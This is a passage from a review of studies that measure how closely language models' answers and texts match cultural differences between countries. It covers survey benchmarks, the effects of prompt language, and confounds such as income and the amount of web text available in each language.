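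Differences in method could explain why these results appear to conflict with the recipe study, which found only weak traces of cultural differences in the models' middle layers. The recipe study examined the wording of recipes, while CultureLens uses direct questions about a named country's customs. Averaging over many situations also makes a weak pattern easier to detect.

A model can arrange countries realistically and still give poor answers about them. When Arif and colleagues added a false statement about a country's customs to the prompt, the share of Llama's free-text answers that matched the real custom fell from 58 to 18 per cent. The distances between countries inside Llama hardly changed (their correlation with the earlier distances was 0.96), so an evaluator who checked only those distances would have missed the drop in accuracy.

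### Changing the language of the prompt

In other studies, researchers change the language of a question without naming a country. If a model's answers in each language reflected the values of that language's speakers, the answers should differ most between languages whose speakers live in very different societies.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 13 actions, such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence, from never justifiable (1) to always justifiable (10). They took the questions from the WVS and the European Values Study, in the languages the interviewers had used. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers.

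The answers varied considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same family. The researchers judged this from a diagram of the clusters and did not report a correlation with linguistic distance. A weak relation could easily be missed in such a diagram, so the result rules out only a strong one.

They then calculated a score for each country, weighting each language by the number of interviews conducted in it. The distances between WEIRD and other countries were smaller than in the survey, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. This unevenness can lower the correlation with the survey distances.

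Some of the shrinking comes from the design. About 86 per cent of interviews in Kenya and 98 per cent in the United States were in English, so the two countries receive nearly the same score however the model answers in Swahili. The distance between Brazil and Portugal is zero because both use only Portuguese. Twelve countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean use only Spanish, which produces another 66 distances of zero. Leaving out pairs that share a language would show how much of the shrinking comes from the model. Some of it almost certainly does, because most pairs of a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD country share no language.

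The effect also depends on the subject. The model's answers about divorce, abortion, homosexuality and similar matters varied much less than people's answers in the survey, and Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the shrinking to these questions. The model condemned bribery and tax evasion in nearly every language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do. A single distance based on all 13 questions therefore mixes questions where the model varies too little with questions where it varies too much.

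A larger study also found that outputs varied with language, but did not find a link to culture. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote passages that were in favour, against or meant to be neutral, and the researchers measured whether the neutral ones were closer to those in favour or those against. Leaving aside variation between individual passages, language accounted for 62 per cent of the differences and the choice of model for 12 per cent.

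The pattern across languages was similar in all 11 models, but it did not match WVS values or a classification of countries into civilisations better than chance. Sixteen languages form only 120 pairs, so the test could have missed a moderate relation. The models also shared one set of translated prompts, so a phrase that sounded more favourable in Greek than in Korean could have pushed them all in the same direction, regardless of Greek or Korean values. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of the prompts' wording.

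### Geography and language predict different things

*Where meanings converge and diverge*, the comparison of word meanings in 81 languages, tests geographic and linguistic distance together. It examines two text encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, rather than chatbot answers. These encoders turn words into lists of numbers and are several years old.

The researchers measured how close each of 196 basic concepts was to every other within each language. For example, "green" might be closer to "long" than to "four". They ranked these distances and checked how closely the rankings agreed between languages. This avoids comparing a Finnish word directly with a Thai one, since an encoder may not make such comparisons reliably.

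In all four groups of words, an increase of one standard deviation in linguistic distance added between 0.016 and 0.026 to the difference in rankings, on a scale from 0 to 2. Geographic distance had a consistent effect only on the group that *Where meanings converge and diverge* labels socio-cultural, where an increase of one standard deviation added about 0.01. The average difference for these words is around 0.9, so this effect is very small.

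The "socio-cultural" group covers less of culture than its label suggests. It includes words for colours, numbers, time and everyday actions, but kinship terms are in the biological group. The finding is therefore weak evidence about customs such as weddings.

The link with linguistic distance may also come simply from spelling. Closely related languages often spell words alike, and the encoders break words into short strings of letters, so similar spellings can lead to similar numbers even if speakers use the words differently. The study's linguistic distance is itself based on how similar the words are, so it would reflect this effect.

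### Would another benchmark have changed the verdict?

Bhatt and Diaz offer the clearest case of the result depending on the benchmark. They compared model-written stories and explanations using BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases two texts share. Texts were slightly more alike for countries with similar scores on Hofstede's dimensions, but slightly less alike for countries with similar World Values Survey (WVS) answers. Both relationships were close to zero, so the safest reading is that the texts hardly followed either benchmark. An evaluator who used only Hofstede's scores might have reported that the texts reflected cultural distance slightly.

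| Study | Benchmark | Likely effect of another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Carichon and colleagues, human recipes | Values map, geography, language, religion | Same direction, different strength |
| Carichon and colleagues, model recipes | The same four | Little, unless it was about food |
| Arif and colleagues | WVS answers | Uncertain with Hofstede's scores |
| Vicario and colleagues | Survey answers and language families | A lexical distance might reveal a weak link |
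| *Where meanings converge and diverge* | Geography and language | The two already give different results |

In the human recipes, the choice of text measure matters more than the choice of distance. New surprise showed a relation to geographic, linguistic and religious distance, but newness showed no relation to any of them. None of the four benchmarks is about food, so a distance based on the ingredients people in each country buy would test the models' recipes more directly.

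In CultureLens, countries in the same region are closer together inside all three models, so a purely geographic benchmark would also have given a positive result. The survey was more informative because it made it possible to remove the effect of geography, after which some agreement remained.

### Mostly small or older models

Most of these results come from small or older models, whose failures are poor evidence about the strongest current models. The recipe study used open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation up to Qwen3, and CultureLens used models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

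Newer models do well on a related task. Daryani and colleagues found that four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, generally placed 40 countries close to their latest surveyed positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers compared positions, not distance matrices, but if every position were exact, every distance on the map would be too. The models' main weakness was tracking change over time. The positions they gave tended to lag several years behind the latest survey, and when a prompt named different years, the models reproduced only part of the change between those years.

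The task is also easier than writing a recipe, because the models answered the survey's own questions about a named country, and texts that discuss the WVS results may well have been in their training data. A model could reproduce a country's published answers and still describe its weddings or meals badly. Accuracy may also vary by country. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude matched local priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States.

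Free text from a newer model is hard to compare for other reasons. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom in five countries. For death in India, 17 of 20 answers used the same image, a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it. For death in China, most answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The embeddings of these two sets of answers could be far apart just because pots and leaves are different things.

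Chang and colleagues did not compare their distances with an outside benchmark, and five countries form only ten pairs. Their data can show that a model's outputs are repetitive, but not whether the distance between India and China is right. With more countries, an evaluator could remove each country's most common image and recalculate the matrix to check whether a few stock images produce most of the distances.

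## Does AI performance fall with distance from the United States?

AI performance falls with distance from the United States in several studies, mostly of older models. But countries culturally far from the United States also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, which may explain the results better than culture does.

The evaluator scores how well a model matches people in each country, then correlates the scores with the countries' distances from the United States. Each country gives one data point, so 40 countries give 40 observations, whereas comparing whole matrices would give 780, one for each pair of countries. No two observations share a country, so the evaluator doesn't need to shuffle labels to test significance, though neighbouring countries are still not fully independent.

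Scoring each country separately can reveal an error that a matrix comparison cannot measure. Suppose a model gives typical American answers whichever country the prompt names. Its errors grow with distance from the United States. But its answers are the same for every country, so all the distances in its matrix are zero and the correlation is undefined.

The result also depends on whether the prompt names a country. If it doesn't, the model gives a single set of answers, which is bound to resemble some populations more than others. The correlation then describes the model's default answers, not how accurately it can describe each country.

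### Which people do language models resemble?

The best-known result of this kind, on default answers, comes from Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023). In *Which Humans?*, they objected to claims that language models respond like "humans", because people differ so much between societies. They put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

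For each nation, the researchers measured similarity by correlating people's average answers with GPT's across 262 variables. Across the 49 nations with a published CFST measure of cultural distance from the United States, similarity tended to be lower where distance was greater (r = −0.70, 95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.82 to −0.52). The relation remained when they allowed for geographic clustering.

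This figure comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract links it to cognitive tasks. In the cognitive task, GPT had to choose the two most closely related of three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair and shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

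A correlation of −0.70 does not prove that GPT's answers are specifically American. Most countries far from the United States are also far from Britain, so a model with British or Dutch values could produce a similar result. An evaluator can check by measuring distance from each country in turn and seeing which country gives the strongest correlation.

### Culture or income?

Atari and colleagues also found that GPT's similarity to a nation's people correlated at 0.85 with both income per person and the UN's Human Development Index, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. They present these figures as further evidence of a WEIRD bias. But income predicts this similarity better than cultural distance does, so it could account for much of the correlation between similarity and cultural distance.

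A partial correlation estimates how much of the link with cultural distance would remain among equally rich countries. It depends on c, the strength of the negative correlation between income and cultural distance:

partial r = (−0.70 + 0.85c) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − c²))

| Correlation between income and cultural distance | Link with cultural distance after removing income |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.45 |
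| −0.7 | −0.28 |
| −0.8 | −0.06 |

The calculation assumes that all three correlations cover the same countries. If income and cultural distance correlate at −0.8, cultural distance explains almost none of the variation in AI performance that income doesn't.

Two years later, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested the parts of "WEIRD" separately in *Whose Values Prevail?* They compared GPT-3.5's answers to 47 WVS questions with people's answers in 64 countries and territories. In a regression on all five parts, income was the strongest predictor of a good match (absolute coefficient 0.47, p = 0.004). Being Western also predicted a better match, though the evidence was weaker (0.32, p = 0.047). Education, industrialization and democracy did not clearly improve the prediction.

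Russia and the main East Asian societies were among the better matches, even though most are not Western. Distance from the United States alone does not easily explain this. Naming the country in the prompt weakened the advantage of rich and Western countries but did not remove it.

### What nine countries can support

*Cultural Authenticity*, published in April 2026, tested what models write about named countries. It used a survey that asked people to name the most important artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture. A model sorted the answers from nine countries into 11 categories, such as cuisine, architecture and religious rituals. The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku about each country's culture, running each of 85 prompts five times, and compared how often each category came up.

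GPT-4o and Claude matched local priorities less well as cultural distance from the United States, measured by CFST, rose. Gemini's match was fairly stable, with no significant trend. GPT-4o matched local priorities best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini did in Germany, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Brazil and India.

With only nine data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, and even one of −0.70 would have a confidence interval from −0.93 to −0.07. A correlation of −0.30 for Gemini would have an interval from −0.80 to 0.46, which overlaps most of that range. The study therefore gives some evidence of a decline in two models, but no evidence that Gemini differs from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified the categories in all three models' texts, which may have favoured its own texts.

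How people's answers were spread across the categories could also affect the trend. All three models tended to cover every category, while people named architecture and physical spaces far more often than anything else. Architecture made up 56 per cent of the Japanese labels but only 32 per cent of the Brazilian ones, so a model that gave all 11 categories equal weight would have a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the Japanese answers and 0.71 with the Brazilian ones. It would score higher for Brazil even if it had no information about either country.

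The same imbalance probably also explains much of the correlation of about 0.97 between the three models' errors. If every model gives architecture far too little weight in every country, that alone will make their errors highly correlated.

### When web text explains the effect of language

The clearest example of distance acting as a proxy for another variable comes from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which examines the helpful character that a chatbot adopts by default. The researchers recorded the internal state of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, as it answered questions normally and as it played roles such as a doctor or a shaman. They then subtracted the average role-playing state from the average normal state to get a direction inside the model that represents the assistant.

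The researchers did this in 31 languages and compared each direction with the English one. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements agreed at 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so random noise cannot explain Swahili's low figure.

Languages with vocabularies less like English had assistant directions less like the English one, but lexical distance was no longer significant (p = 0.176) when Yoo and colleagues added each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Web share was a strong predictor in the joint regression (coefficient 0.697, p < 0.001). An evaluator who tested only lexical distance might have concluded that linguistic distance changes the model's character.

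Linguistic distance may still have an effect. With 30 languages besides English, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, especially when the two predictors overlap. But at least part of the apparent effect of distance came from differences in how much text each language has online.

Web share also leaves some of the differences unexplained. Chinese has one of the largest shares, yet its similarity to English was only 0.62, lower than for any other language with plenty of web text. Qwen's developer probably used even more Chinese text than Common Crawl's share suggests, which makes the exception harder to explain. Languages that Qwen splits into more pieces per character were also less similar to English, even after adjusting for web share.

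### Distance from English or from Spanish?

Distance from the United States is a natural measure if English is a model's best language, but that may not be true. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 short puzzles in 12 languages. In one puzzle, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers answered 94 to 98 per cent correctly in every language.

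The first two rows below show how much the models' accuracy changes, on the regression's scale, when lexical distance increases by one standard deviation. A negative number means accuracy falls with distance.

| | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of distance from Spanish | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| Effect of distance from English | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Accuracy in Spanish | 94% | 92% | 91% |
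| Accuracy in English | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Accuracy in Japanese | 59% | 59% | 51% |

Distance from Spanish predicted accuracy much better than distance from English. This result is partly circular, because the researchers chose Spanish after seeing that models did well in it. Models also scored high in Italian and Catalan, which are close to Spanish, so the measure may mainly separate Romance languages from the rest.

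The regression also treats thousands of answers as independent evidence about distance, although they cover only 12 languages, so its very small p-values are unreliable. The simpler finding that English was not clearly the best language for any of the three models is more reliable.

Moskvina and colleagues also found that the number of speakers mattered more for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, so a measure of distance may also reflect differences in script. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared model answers with opinion surveys and concluded that skill in a language does not guarantee a good match with its speakers' cultural values.

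### Other causes that vary with distance

The most obvious alternative explanation to cultural distance is the amount of training text. A model trained on little text about a country has less chance of learning how people there live. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models consistently matched opinion poorly in Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. All five countries are poorer than the United States, are culturally unlike it and produce much less of the web's text, so we can't tell from these results which of these differences explain the poor matches.

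Qi and colleagues found that the share of people online did not explain why models match rich or Western countries better. Internet freedom explained part of the effect, perhaps because censorship keeps some opinions out of the training data. But models also matched the East Asian and Russian group well, even though its internet freedom was not especially high.

A poorly translated prompt can lower a model's score. Yoo and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate their prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations. If the translations were worse in languages with little web text, this could have produced some of the pattern they found. Poor translation is a less likely cause in the comprehension study, because linguists adapted the puzzles into their native languages.

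People's answering styles also affect how closely a model's answers match theirs. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with the European Social Survey and found the best match for Sweden and the worst for Bulgaria. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale, so their answers would match those of people who avoid extreme answers even if the models had no information about those people's values.

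The developer's nationality seems to matter less. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that both Chinese and American models answered questions about morals and values more like American participants than Chinese ones. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used Hofstede's dimensions and likewise found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to the United States than to China. However, the American models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran among the six countries tested. These rankings depend partly on constants that Luther and Brown added to centre the models' scores, so different constants could change which country is nearest.

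### Comparing models with surveys directly

An evaluator with survey data for a country can directly measure how far a model's answers are from those of the country's people, without relying on the country's distance from the United States.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared GPT models with 107 countries and territories, later extending the work to GPT-4o. They asked five models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and measured the straight-line distance between each model's position on the map and each country's. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10).

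Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but the change varied enormously:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default position was near Finland's, but it did far worse when asked to answer as a Finnish person than when asked to answer as a Jordanian. A forecast based on distance from the United States would have ranked the two countries in the opposite order.

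Naming the country does not always reduce the bias towards the United States, though. When Luther and Brown asked eight models to answer as French people, every model's scores were closer to the United States' scores than to France's.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Michalak and colleagues repeated Tao and colleagues' method with five open models. They also used software that repeatedly rewrites the instruction and keeps the version with the smallest map distances. They tuned the instruction on four fifths of the countries and tested it on the rest. The table gives average distances, using the rewriting method that worked best overall.

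| | No country named | Country named | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Much of the mismatch therefore depends on the prompt rather than on a fixed limit to what the model knows. But the software optimised answers to only ten survey questions, and Eren and colleagues warn that a smaller distance on the map does not guarantee appropriate behaviour in conversation or longer writing.

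### What direct comparison gains and loses

Direct comparison shows the size and direction of an error, such as too much emphasis on self-expression in Jordan. It also does not require assuming that the model's values are centred on the United States.

Placing a model on the map requires survey data and answers from the model. When Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models on the map's questions, two refused too many to be placed. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to rate homosexuality or abortion. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about 3 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. One model's position is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company.

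The choice of score matters too. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgements with WVS answers on 19 topics in 55 countries. Gemma 2 9B had a correlation of 0.44, but this figure combines differences between topics with differences between countries. A model could get a positive correlation without distinguishing between countries, because people nearly everywhere condemn some actions more than others. Calculating the correlation separately for each topic would avoid this.

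Evaluators can calculate distance from the United States for more countries and use it with any task, including free text about weddings or food. But it only predicts where a model may do badly, so they still need local evidence to find out whether it does.

Where there is data on how well a model matches people in different countries, the choice of countries can help separate culture from other explanations, such as income. India and Mexico are culturally closer to the United States than Japan is, but Japan is richer. A model should match Indians and Mexicans better than Japanese people if cultural distance drives performance, and Japanese people best if income matters more. A few dozen countries chosen this way could settle the question, though these three alone cannot.
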